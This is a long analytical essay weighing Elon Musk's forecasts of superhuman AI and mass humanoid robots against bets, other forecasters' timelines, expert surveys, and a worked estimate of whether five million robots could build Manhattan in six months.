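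The result bears directly on Musk's latest forecast. On 31 August he wrote that by the end of 2027 AI would be superhuman at "anything digital", meaning every task that involves no physical work. That includes choosing between two research proposals, so the forecast will fail if AI is not superhuman at this within a year. It is possible that AI will improve that quickly, since it only began resolving famous open problems in large numbers within the past year.

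Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares the August post with the April 2024 forecast and concludes that Musk has simply pushed back the date from 2025 to 2027. On that reading, the date moved 24 months in just under 29, a slippage of 0.84 months per month. The comparison is a little unfair because the claim also changed. An AI could be smarter than any human overall and still be worse than some people at some digital tasks, so the new forecast is a stronger claim. In January, Musk had said that AI could "probably" already do half or more of the jobs that don't involve "shaping atoms", which left about two years for AI to become able to do the rest.

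### The bets

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, has tried three times to get Musk to bet money on his dates. He first tried in 2022, after Musk forecast AGI by 2029. Marcus offered $100,000 and proposed five tests, of which AI would have to pass at least three. The tests were to follow the plot of a film, answer questions about a novel that go beyond the literal text, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert user, and turn proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake, and others raised the pot to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on his website, but Musk never replied.

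In April 2024 Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million that AI would not be smarter than the smartest individual humans by the end of 2025. An investor, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million within moments, according to Marcus's open letter to Musk, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk again did not answer, even when the *Wall Street Journal* asked his staff. In a prediction market, 93 per cent thought Musk wouldn't take the bet, and Marcus agreed because he thought Musk's claim was almost certainly untrue. Marcus would have won the bet. His third offer, another $1 million, followed the August 2026 post and has had no reply.

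Wadhwa and Marcus argued in 2022 that Musk should either take the bet or admit that his forecasts were off-the-cuff hunches. But his silence is weak evidence about what he believes, because a man that rich has other reasons to ignore a bet. To somebody worth a trillion dollars, $1 million is what ten cents is to a person with $100,000, and the embarrassment of losing to Marcus would matter much more than the money.

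Musk might also have won the 2022 bet. It would have run until 2029, and AI looks far closer to passing three of the five tests than it did then. For instance, OpenAI has published research proofs with versions that a computer can check, which is close to what the fifth test requires. Marcus disagrees. In September he wrote that of ten similar challenges he had set at the end of 2024, the number AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". That seems too harsh for the mathematical challenge.

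Those ten challenges are the basis of the one bet that somebody accepted. On 30 December 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above about 91 per cent. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage allow roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of human work for each task, and leave the verdict to a panel of judges.

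Their bet is a fairly good test of Musk's August forecast, though neither of them had him in mind. It has the same deadline, and they left out every task that involves physical action. Four of the tasks are ones an ordinary adult could manage, such as following a new film or learning a video game within hours. Others are much harder, including writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize, all with little or no human involvement. If AI can do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, it can do all ten. Musk's forecast is therefore wrong if Brundage loses, and could be wrong even if Brundage wins, because he needs only eight.

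Nobody has offered to bet on the all-humans forecast, and the terms of such a bet would be difficult to write. In 2024 Marcus left the forecast aside because he didn't understand it, and asked what "sentient compute" was.

### What a record of lateness shows

The best-known deadlines Musk has missed are for driverless cars. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in June 2025 to a small group of riders in part of Austin, Texas, with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. Asked when these safety monitors would be removed, he said "Probably within a month or two", according to Teslarati. The first rides without them came about seven months later. Morris adds two examples from 2024. The Cybertruck, Tesla's pickup, arrived more than two years late, and SpaceX's first flight to Mars had moved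 from 2024 to 2029.

Musk calls himself "pathologically optimistic". Marcus thinks Musk's errors always run in the direction that raises Tesla's share price. Whatever the cause, nearly all the errors point the same way, so a reader can correct for them. Without other evidence, it is reasonable to assume a later date than the one Musk gives.

It is hard to say how much later, because the record contains fewer separate tests than it seems to. Musk's posts and interviews of March, April, May and December 2024 all named 2025, so they count as a single miss. Critics also collect his failed forecasts more eagerly than his successful ones. In March 2026 he predicted that xAI would catch up with its main rivals within the year. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that by August xAI's Grok 4.6 was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on a widely used index of AI performance and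 just behind Anthropic's best model. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but in August the forecast was close to correct.

Musk's missed dates are a reason to doubt the year he gives for an event, but they are very little evidence about whether it will happen. The Cybertruck and Tesla's robotaxis both exist now, though there are fewer than the million robotaxis he forecast.

Musk's driverless-car forecasts are also an imperfect guide to his AI forecasts because they were about his own company, and a chief executive may announce an impossible deadline partly to hurry his engineers. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, the year Musk had named for Tesla. He would have been right if he had predicted only that some company would be running driverless taxis by then. His AI forecasts don't depend on one company,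 and any of half a dozen could make them come true.

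## How other forecasters date comparable events

Hardly anyone besides Musk forecasts when AI will exceed all humans combined, but others forecast when it will match or beat individual experts. Heads of AI companies mostly expect that between 2027 and 2031, and Musk's date of 2030 or 2031 falls within that range. Some independent modellers now expect it even sooner, while the median forecast from a large panel of experts is 2050. Comparing these dates with Musk's requires an estimate of how long AI would take to get from matching one expert to matching eight billion people.

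### Altman, Amodei and Hassabis

In 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". On 21 June 2026, the day Musk replied to Diamandis, Fortune published an update of a September 2025 story about the remark, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The headline's "surpass human intelligence" is a higher standard than the one Altman described. AI arguably met Altman's standard in 2026, when it began to resolve famous open problems in mathematics.

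Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, comes closest to forecasting Musk's event, because he predicts a whole population of AIs, a "country of geniuses in a data center." In February 2026 he expected it within one to three years and was nearly certain of it by 2035, according to Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez's *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (2026) reported that the country would have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

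Eight billion people are 160 times as many as 50 million geniuses. If the number of geniuses grew 2.5-fold a year, like the world's AI compute, it would reach eight billion in about five and a half years. At the 25-fold rate, which combines more chips with falling prices, it would take about 19 months. Counting from Amodei's dates, the number would reach eight billion between autumn 2028 and summer 2034, with Musk's window near the middle. This surely undervalues a Nobel winner by counting one as a single ordinary person. If each were worth ten ordinary people, the slower rate would give three years, the same interval Musk gave in Riyadh.

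Amodei's date has also moved later. Lockwood quotes him as saying in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Over the next 13 months, the middle of his range moved about 13 months later, a slippage of about one month per month, although he had changed the wording of the event. He told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there", which is a large margin for a forecast of one to three years.

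Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has changed his forecast less. He uses AGI in roughly its usual sense, and in 2025 he said it was "probably three to five years away". A sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, found this hard to reconcile with his view that AI was still far from being able to invent a game like Go. In 2026 he told a Stanford audience "2030 plus or minus a year", according to Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that in May he still broadly expected 2030 but thought 2029 possible, because he was more confident that the industry had found the right technical path.

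### The modellers' dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, dates AI milestones separately. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and gives the top-expert AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

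The main reason for such early dates was a report by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

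They then kept only the model runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In those runs the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date was later because the implied growth was slower. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

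Other close observers have also moved their forecasts earlier, though not all by as much. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that report, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worried that some people were overreacting. He also reported that Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Amodei in February, now expected superintelligence by 2030.

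### From one expert to eight billion people

Explicit models give a shorter interval than Musk's three years, but theirs ends at superintelligence. The AI Futures Project starts from the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. With the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, superintelligence follows a year later.

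Changing one setting from Kokotajlo's value of 3.0 to Eli Lifland's 2.1 lengthens that year to 1.75 years. The setting is the rate at which AI improves at research taste, roughly the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and neither forecaster can measure that rate directly. Tom Davidson's much simpler model also gives about a year to superintelligence, if better software alone can keep the acceleration going.

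In August the AI Futures Project lowered its probability of very fast transitions by including the time needed to train new models on each software improvement. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, also adjusted the results by hand. He capped the time from automated coder to top-expert AI at two, five or ten years in three-quarters of his simulations, because AI might speed up chip production. In a quarter of them he set a minimum of six months to allow for unforeseen delays. These adjustments are sensible, but much of the interval still depends on judgement.

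Exceeding the sum of human intelligence also requires running enough copies of a capable AI. Suppose AI matches top experts by the end of 2027 and each copy needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, Carlsmith's central figure for a brain. If compute keeps growing at its present rate, all the world's AI chips could then run about 200 million copies, a fortieth of the human population. The number of copies would match the population about four years later through growth in chips alone, or in a little over two years if software efficiency also doubled every year.

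Musk's three years is therefore a reasonable guess for this step. It would be too long if superintelligent AI quickly made its own software more efficient, and too short if the first copies needed far more computing than a brain does.

### Surveys and forecasting sites

The newest large expert survey gives much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected between 20 April and 11 May from AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) and others. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that panel members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which suggests they take the task fairly seriously.

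The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

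The 2050 figure leaves out the 20 per cent chance that it does not happen this century. Multiplying the figures gives about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the chance reaches 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. Part of the delay may be the time it takes a majority of experts to agree.

An older and larger survey shows how much wording affects forecasts. In 2023, 2,778 AI researchers gave dates for two events that AI Impacts defines in almost the same way. They gave even odds that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and even odds that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second event should not come 69 years after the first. At least one of the dates must badly misstate what the researchers believed.

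*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that anyone can answer. The system must pass a long Turing test and show some physical skill by assembling a model car, among other requirements. In November 2026 or shortly after, the estimate from about 1,900 forecasters was 15 April 2030.

### How the dates moved

| Forecaster and event | In 2025 | Spring 2026 | Latest |
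|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, smarter than almost all humans, later "country of geniuses" | 2026 or 2027 | no new date | early 2027 to early 2029 (February 2026) |
| Hassabis, AGI | 2028 to 2030 | about 2030 | about 2030, perhaps 2029 (May 2026) |
| Lifland, automated coder | early 2032 | mid-2030 | superhuman researcher, a later milestone, likely in 2027 (November 2026) |
| Metaculus, general AI | April 2030, then October 2033 | September 2032 | April 2030 (late 2026) |

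In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance to a date between October 2026 and April 2038. The Metaculus estimate then moved three and a half years later before returning to a date eleven days from its early 2025 position. The March 2026 figure comes from a copy of the Metaculus page kept by the Longterm Wiki.

The AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts later, then earlier. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. By April, coding agents had improved faster than the forecasters expected. Partly for that reason and partly because of the METR report, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians forward by about a year and a half each.

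Musk's date for AI exceeding all humans combined also moved later between the end of 2024 and the start of 2026, but unlike the modellers' dates, it has not moved earlier again. His June forecast sounded extreme at the time, but it is now more cautious than theirs.

### Why the groups disagree

Predicting early dates helps company leaders raise money and recruit staff. Anthropic has filed for a share sale, as SpaceX did before Musk's June post. But leaders also see unreleased models, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic, and that they will perhaps be wrong by only a few years.

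Amodei's spending is more cautious than his forecast. He told Patel that he was confident about the technology but less sure when the revenue would follow, and that a slight miscalculation could ruin the company (Fortune, 2026). His explanation is coherent, because a company can be right about AI and still go bankrupt by buying its chips a year too early, so his caution does not necessarily mean that he privately doubts the date.

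Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders a little faster. Todd found that events the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18. If events take up to three times as long as forecast, Amodei's one to three years becomes early 2027 to early 2035, and Musk's four or five years becomes mid-2030 to mid-2041. This correction worked over months and may not hold over years, but it is better than taking the leaders' dates as they stand.

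The expert panel's answers suggest that it tends to expect progress to slow down. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80 per cent success, based on how long they take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the spring survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling in about seven months, but gave only a 50 per cent chance of eight hours by 2030. If that means mid-2030, the next doubling would take nearly three years. METR reported a model at three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

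Modellers have biases too. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to spend their careers forecasting it, and the AI Futures Project admits that its members may have unconsciously chosen model settings that confirmed their views. Forecasters who are right about the next year may also be wrong about later ones. Respondents to an AI Futures Project survey were about right on AI's 2025 test scores, and their median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same scores and still give very different dates if one of them thinks the tests are a poor guide to general ability.

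### The case for much later dates

METR's findings concern AI that does AI research, while Musk's forecast covers all human intelligence. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that these findings therefore contain no evidence about the step from a superhuman researcher to AI that matches top experts in everything. AI research, like mathematics, suits automation because computers can score the results quickly. But even the cleverest researcher can't find out in a month whether a school reform improved adult earnings, and much of what an experienced manager or surgeon knows was never written down. If AI needs that kind of data, collecting it could take decades.

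AI may also have caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic's extra compute for experiments is a likely cause. If AI caused 40 per cent of the doubling in pace instead of 80, it would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3 instead of 1.7, and the case for a feedback loop would be much weaker. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

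Past forecasts give another reason for doubt. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within six months, but according to the Effective Altruism Forum post, this had not come true even at Anthropic. FutureSearch (2025), which worked on the *AI 2027* forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors expected. It quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who answered a question about the bottlenecks with "Actually making it work." A system that succeeds nine times in ten makes an impressive demonstration, but hospitals and banks may have to wait years for the one they need, which fails only once in 10,000.

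Someone who accepts all this can reasonably expect AI to dominate mathematics and programming in the 2020s and the rest of intellectual work in the 2040s. If Musk's forecast is read as a claim about work, it would then be about 15 years early, because AI can't do humanity's total work while it is shut out of most occupations.

Those who expect earlier dates reply that a superhuman AI researcher would work on this problem by inventing methods that learn from less data or carry skills from one field to another. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* names this as its biggest disagreement with those who expect slow progress. It predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to make today's lists of obstacles irrelevant. That is possible, but the prediction is about AI that doesn't exist yet, while the slow feedback from schools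 and hospitals can already be observed.

The 2050 median is hard to defend. The panel answered before the second half of 2026, when AI began resolving famous problems and METR found the acceleration at Anthropic. The panel's short-term forecasts were also already too slow. But moving the median ten years earlier would still put it around 2040, well after Musk's date.

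## Could five million robots build Manhattan in six months?

Holz's claim about Manhattan, which Musk applauded in June, is easier to test than Musk's forecast that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence, because robots and hours are easy to count. If the robots worked as well as human builders, five million of them could supply about two and a half times the labour needed. Six months might be enough to assemble the city, but probably not to design it and make its parts as well. The five million robots also don't exist yet. Tesla has probably built around 10,000, mostly for testing.

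### The labour

Half a year is about 4,380 hours, so five million robots working around the clock would supply 22 billion hours of work. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so this equals 11 million years of human work. Matching it in six months would take 22 million people, well over twice the number who work in construction in the United States.

The Empire State Building is a good basis for estimating the labor needed to build Manhattan, since it is in Manhattan and its builders were famously fast. They spent about seven million hours on it, or roughly three hours per square foot of floor. Manhattan's buildings total about 1.7 billion square feet. The city's first subway line gives a rough estimate of the labor needed for the subway. Nearly 8,000 workers took four and a half years to build nine miles, which comes to about 12 million hours a mile if each worked 3,000 hours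 a year.

| Work | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 1.7 billion square feet at 3 hours each | 5.1 billion |
| Subway | 100 miles at 12 million hours each | 1.2 billion |
| Streets, sewers, cables, bridges, road tunnels | a guess | 2 billion |
| Total | | 8.3 billion |

The floor area is approximate and the last row is only a guess, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. Even if every row were twice as large, the total would be under 17 billion hours. The table covers only work on the site, though, and leaves out the work of rolling the steel, making the windows and driving the trucks.

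A calculation based on house building gives a similar answer. In *Rapid Construction Techniques*, a 2023 essay on humanoid robots, Vernon estimates that a modern house takes 1,500 to 5,000 hours of labour. Holz's robots could therefore build 4 million to 15 million houses in six months, compared with the roughly 900,000 homes in Manhattan.

Vernon argues that a hundred robots could build most houses in a day. That is slightly optimistic, because a hundred robots supply only 2,400 hours of work a day and a large house would take two days. But the reasoning applies well to a city. Houses take months mainly because nobody is working on them most of the time. Crews go home at night, and the plumber has to wait for the electrician. A robot could work almost without a break and switch from carpentry to plumbing by loading another program. Manhattan has about 45,000 buildings, so five million robots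 would come to about 110 per building, close to Vernon's hundred. Vernon also anticipated Holz, writing that a rural county could become "as grand as Dubai within a few months".

### What more robots can't speed up

Five million robots on Manhattan's 59 square kilometres would have about 12 square metres each, roughly a parking space. That is crowded but workable. The Empire State Building's plot had only 2.3 square metres for each of the roughly 3,400 people who worked there at the busiest stage. They could spread out over many floors, and so could the robots after the first few weeks. Crowding would be worst at the start, when all the work is in the ground.

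Electricity isn't a serious obstacle either. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* puts Optimus's power use at about 0.3 kilowatts, so five million robots would draw 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of one large power station. If each robot spent a fifth of its time charging, the workforce would still supply 17.5 billion hours, twice the total in the table.

Supplying the materials would be harder. If buildings weigh about 1.5 tonnes per square metre of floor, Manhattan's weigh around 240 million tonnes. Delivering that in six months means 1.3 million tonnes a day, or 66,000 trucks carrying 20 tonnes each, one every 1.3 seconds. Manhattan's bridges and tunnels carry several hundred thousand vehicles a day, so they could handle the trucks, but they would have to be built first. Barges could carry much of the material.

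Manhattan would need about 35 million tonnes of steel if every building used as much per square foot as the Empire State Building. That is nearly as much as American mills make in half a year, but less than 4 per cent of what the world's mills make in that time. Most of Manhattan's buildings are lower and lighter, so the true figure is probably smaller. The world's mills could supply the steel, but only if other customers waited or somebody started stockpiling well in advance.

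Tall buildings also have to go up floor by floor. The steel frame of the Empire State Building rose about four and a half storeys a week. At that speed, 102 storeys would take 23 of the 26 weeks available, leaving three weeks for the foundations and for finishing the top floors. With concrete, crews usually pour the next floor within a few days, although the concrete needs about 28 days to reach its design strength. At one floor every three days, a concrete tower would reach about 60 storeys in six months.

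The number of cranes is another limit. A crane that lifted 50 tonnes an hour without stopping would lift about 220,000 tonnes in six months, so the city would need at least 1,100 cranes and probably several thousand. The robots would need them for heavy pieces such as steel beams, which can weigh several tonnes each and which extra robots could not carry to the fortieth floor. The total weight is less of a problem, because each robot's share is 48 tonnes, or about 260 kilograms a day, which a person could carry.

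Builders have beaten these speeds by doing much of the work beforehand. In 2015 the Chinese company Broad Group assembled a 57-storey tower in Changsha in 19 working days, after spending about four and a half months making its parts in a factory. Vernon describes a contest in the 1980s in which a crew built a house in under three hours without prefabricated parts, but a team of professionals had spent months planning it.

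So Holz's estimate is most plausible for assembly alone. If the plans were finished, the modules built and the steel delivered, six months would be fast but not absurd. The whole project, starting from the decision to build, would more likely take several years, since even very capable AI designers would have to wait for factories to make the parts. The estimate also assumes a bare island with no residents, owners or lawsuits. Vernon points out that permits that take weeks are tolerable when a house takes a year to build, but not when it takes a day. He suggests that inspectors could watch video from the robots and order corrections immediately.

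People put up the real Manhattan's buildings when they expected somebody to pay for them, which explains why it took centuries better than a shortage of workers does. A second Manhattan finished in six months would need more than a million residents who wanted to move there.

### How good would the robots have to be?

The table's 8.3 billion hours are hours of human work, so the robots would need to work at about 38 per cent of a human builder's pace to finish on time. In September, Rodney Brooks put the figure for humanoids below 1 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, the robots would do 220 million hours of human work in six months, enough for about thirty Empire State Buildings.

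Even that may be too generous, because it assumes that a slow robot eventually finishes. An October report by MIT Technology Review, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), found that the most advanced robots can do complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail at anything outside their training data. Every building site is different and changes daily. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, said in January that no company building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful.

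The start-up Physical Intelligence reported that a robot running its model π0.7 nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task nobody had trained it to do. This is a sign of progress because the robot combined skills it had learned separately, as builders must. But it didn't fully succeed, and in construction an incomplete weld can be worse than no weld.

Vernon replies to this kind of worry by comparing construction with driving. Cutting a board in the wrong place does less harm than running over a pedestrian, so robots could start work before they were reliable, with people to correct them. That is reasonable for houses, but mistakes are more dangerous in towers, and five million robots would need 50,000 human supervisors on each shift even if one person could watch a hundred.

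### How many robots exist

Tesla doesn't publish the number of Optimus robots it has built. Its figures for the third quarter of 2026 included an exact count of 464,391 vehicles, but covered only vehicles and energy storage (Tesla, 2026). The factory capacity table in Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) had only a dash for Optimus, and Hale (2026) reports in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that the dash is still there.

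The best available figures come from an article in *The Information*, which reported that Tesla built a few dozen Optimus robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August (cited in Lambert, 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). If the factory in Fremont, California, has made 300 to 700 a week since the start of August, Tesla has built about 5,000 to 13,000 robots.

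Tesla uses most of them for testing, training and collecting data. Some work in supervised areas of its own factories, doing specific tasks that engineers have programmed. The version Tesla plans to sell is a different one, and it still has to pass stricter durability tests. Lambert also reports fragile hands, misaligned parts and suppliers whose quality drops as volumes rise.

At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, Musk said he expected "a very useful robot", made at scale, in roughly the fourth quarter of 2027. The Fremont line should eventually make a million a year, but Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) points out that he did not promise that rate for 2027. Tesla has also begun building a second robot factory, in Austin, Texas. Its target is 10 million robots a year, according to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of Tesla's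 second-quarter earnings call.

| Output | Where the figure comes from | Time to make five million |
|---|---|---|
| 500 a week | roughly the August rate | 190 years |
| 1,000 a week | managers' target for the end of 2026 | 96 years |
| 20,000 a week | eventual target for Fremont | just under 5 years |
| 11 million a year | targets for Fremont and Austin together | five and a half months |

If Tesla met both targets, it would take about as long to make the robots as Holz gives them to build Manhattan. Output would first have to grow about 400-fold from the August rate.

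### Musk's earlier targets for Optimus

Musk's first production targets for Optimus were far too high. Quartr's *Tesla (TSLA) Tesla All-Hands summary* records a goal of 5,000 robots "this year", meaning 2025, according to techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*. That would have meant almost 100 a week, but Tesla was making only a few dozen a week in the spring of 2026. Tesla has probably made more than 5,000 by now, about a year late.

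Mass production has slipped further. According to Longport, Tesla originally planned it for 2025 and then postponed it to the end of 2026. The target is now the fourth quarter of 2027, about two years after the original date. Musk set the original target less than two years ago, so it has slipped by at least a year for every year that has passed.

Parts of the record are more encouraging. Tesla said the first production line would start before the end of 2026, and by December it was running, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on the shareholder meeting. The 2027 date hasn't changed since October, though that is only two months. Musk has also been fairly open about the difficulty. On the second-quarter call he described Optimus as "one of the hardest things to solve", according to a transcript on AllMind, and in December he said mass production was 10 to 100 times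 harder than designing the prototype.

### A billion robots by 2036

Musk brought forward his forecast of the robot population even as the production dates slipped. In 2024 he agreed with Holz that there would be about a billion humanoids in the 2040s. In September 2026 he predicted more than a billion within ten years (Gomez, 2026, *Elon Musk says robots could outnumber humans*). The new date, 2036, is four to thirteen years earlier.

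Growing from 10,000 robots to a billion takes nearly 17 doublings, so the number would have to double about every seven months to get there in the ten years Musk allows. Other companies make humanoids too, and if the world already has 100,000 of them, doubling every nine months would be enough.

Forethought estimates a slower rate, about a year per doubling. One of its two methods calculates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the pace would earn $240,000, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories costs more than renting existing ones, which lengthens the payback time to a year or two, though cheap AI managers might shorten it again. The other method compares the yearly output of American factories with the value of their buildings and machines,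 and gives a similar estimate.

If the number of humanoid robots doubled every year from 10,000, it would reach five million at the end of 2035, a billion in 2043 and ten billion in 2046. These dates fit Musk's 2024 answer much better than his 2026 one, and the last is within about a year of Holz's figure of ten billion by 2045. But Forethought's estimate applies only once robots have the necessary skill, which they don't yet have.

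The best argument for Musk's faster date is that carmakers could switch to making robots, as they switched to tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. Todd estimates the possible output by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, and a robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If carmakers converted half of that capacity, they could make more than 800 million robots a year. Todd thinks they might reach that rate in under five years. He expects it to take much longer without the car factories, because going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year.

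But weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. One of Todd's readers objected that an electric car is a simple machine with generous tolerances, whereas a humanoid needs dozens of joints with tight ones, and thought the change would take 20 years. The current supply of gears supports this objection. Many robot joints contain a harmonic reducer, a compact gear that turns a motor's fast spin into slow, precise movement. A million Optimus robots would need 14 million of them, six times what the world now makes in a year, according to *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！* (QbitAI, 2026). At that rate, the world makes enough for about 170,000 robots a year, and Holz's five million would take thirty years of production.

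Asked about the gears at the meeting, Musk said Tesla was inventing new ways to make them. Some of these are more than ten times as efficient as existing methods, according to *特斯拉股东会实录* (Cailian Press, 2026). A tenfold rise in world output would provide gears for 1.7 million robots a year, enough for Fremont but not for Austin. Chips are also in short supply. Musk doesn't think today's suppliers can make enough for Optimus production to grow, and Tesla's own chip factory should reach volume production only in late 2028.

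Some banks expect a large market for humanoid robots, but later than Musk does. Barclays forecasts $200 billion by 2035, according to KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*. At $20,000 each, that would buy 10 million robots a year, while reaching a billion by 2036 would take an average of 100 million a year. Morgan Stanley expects about a billion by 2050.

### Does a builder need legs?

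Many roboticists think Tesla is making the wrong kind of robot. RJ Scaringe, who runs the carmaker Rivian, told CNN that every direction in which a joint can move requires "a motor, an actuator, a gearbox and a motor drive". His other company, Mind Robotics, builds factory robots without legs, because factory floors are flat. He has a product to sell, but simpler robots would ease the shortage of gears, since a robot with half the joints needs roughly half as many gears.

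Critics also cite Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that it is easy to make computers do well on adult intelligence tests but hard to make them walk and grasp like a one-year-old. AI's recent success in mathematics and slow progress on physical tasks suggest that his observation still applies. The hand may be the hardest part to build. Musk has said that it must survive heavy wear, stay soft enough to handle delicate objects, and repeat movements without damaging its sensors. *They're coming for our bodies* (Shah, 2026) calls the humanoid a Silicon Valley fantasy and contrasts it with the specialised mechanical arms that already work in factories and operating theatres.

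The usual defence of humanoid robots is that people designed tools, stairs and vehicles for human bodies. Vernon thinks a humanoid can use all the equipment and techniques builders have developed over centuries. Forethought expects many of the first robots to be humanoid for the same reason, but thinks other shapes will outcompete them once designers no longer have to make equipment that people can use.

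Both sides are partly right about building sites. Builders climb ladders and step over pipes, so legs are much more useful there than in Scaringe's factory, and a robot that can use any tool can work with the ones builders already have. But humanoids are poorly suited to digging foundations or lifting beams. A contractor with $100 billion to spend on building Manhattan would probably buy far fewer than five million humanoids and spend the rest on automatic cranes, excavators and concrete pumps.

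### From cheap robots to high incomes

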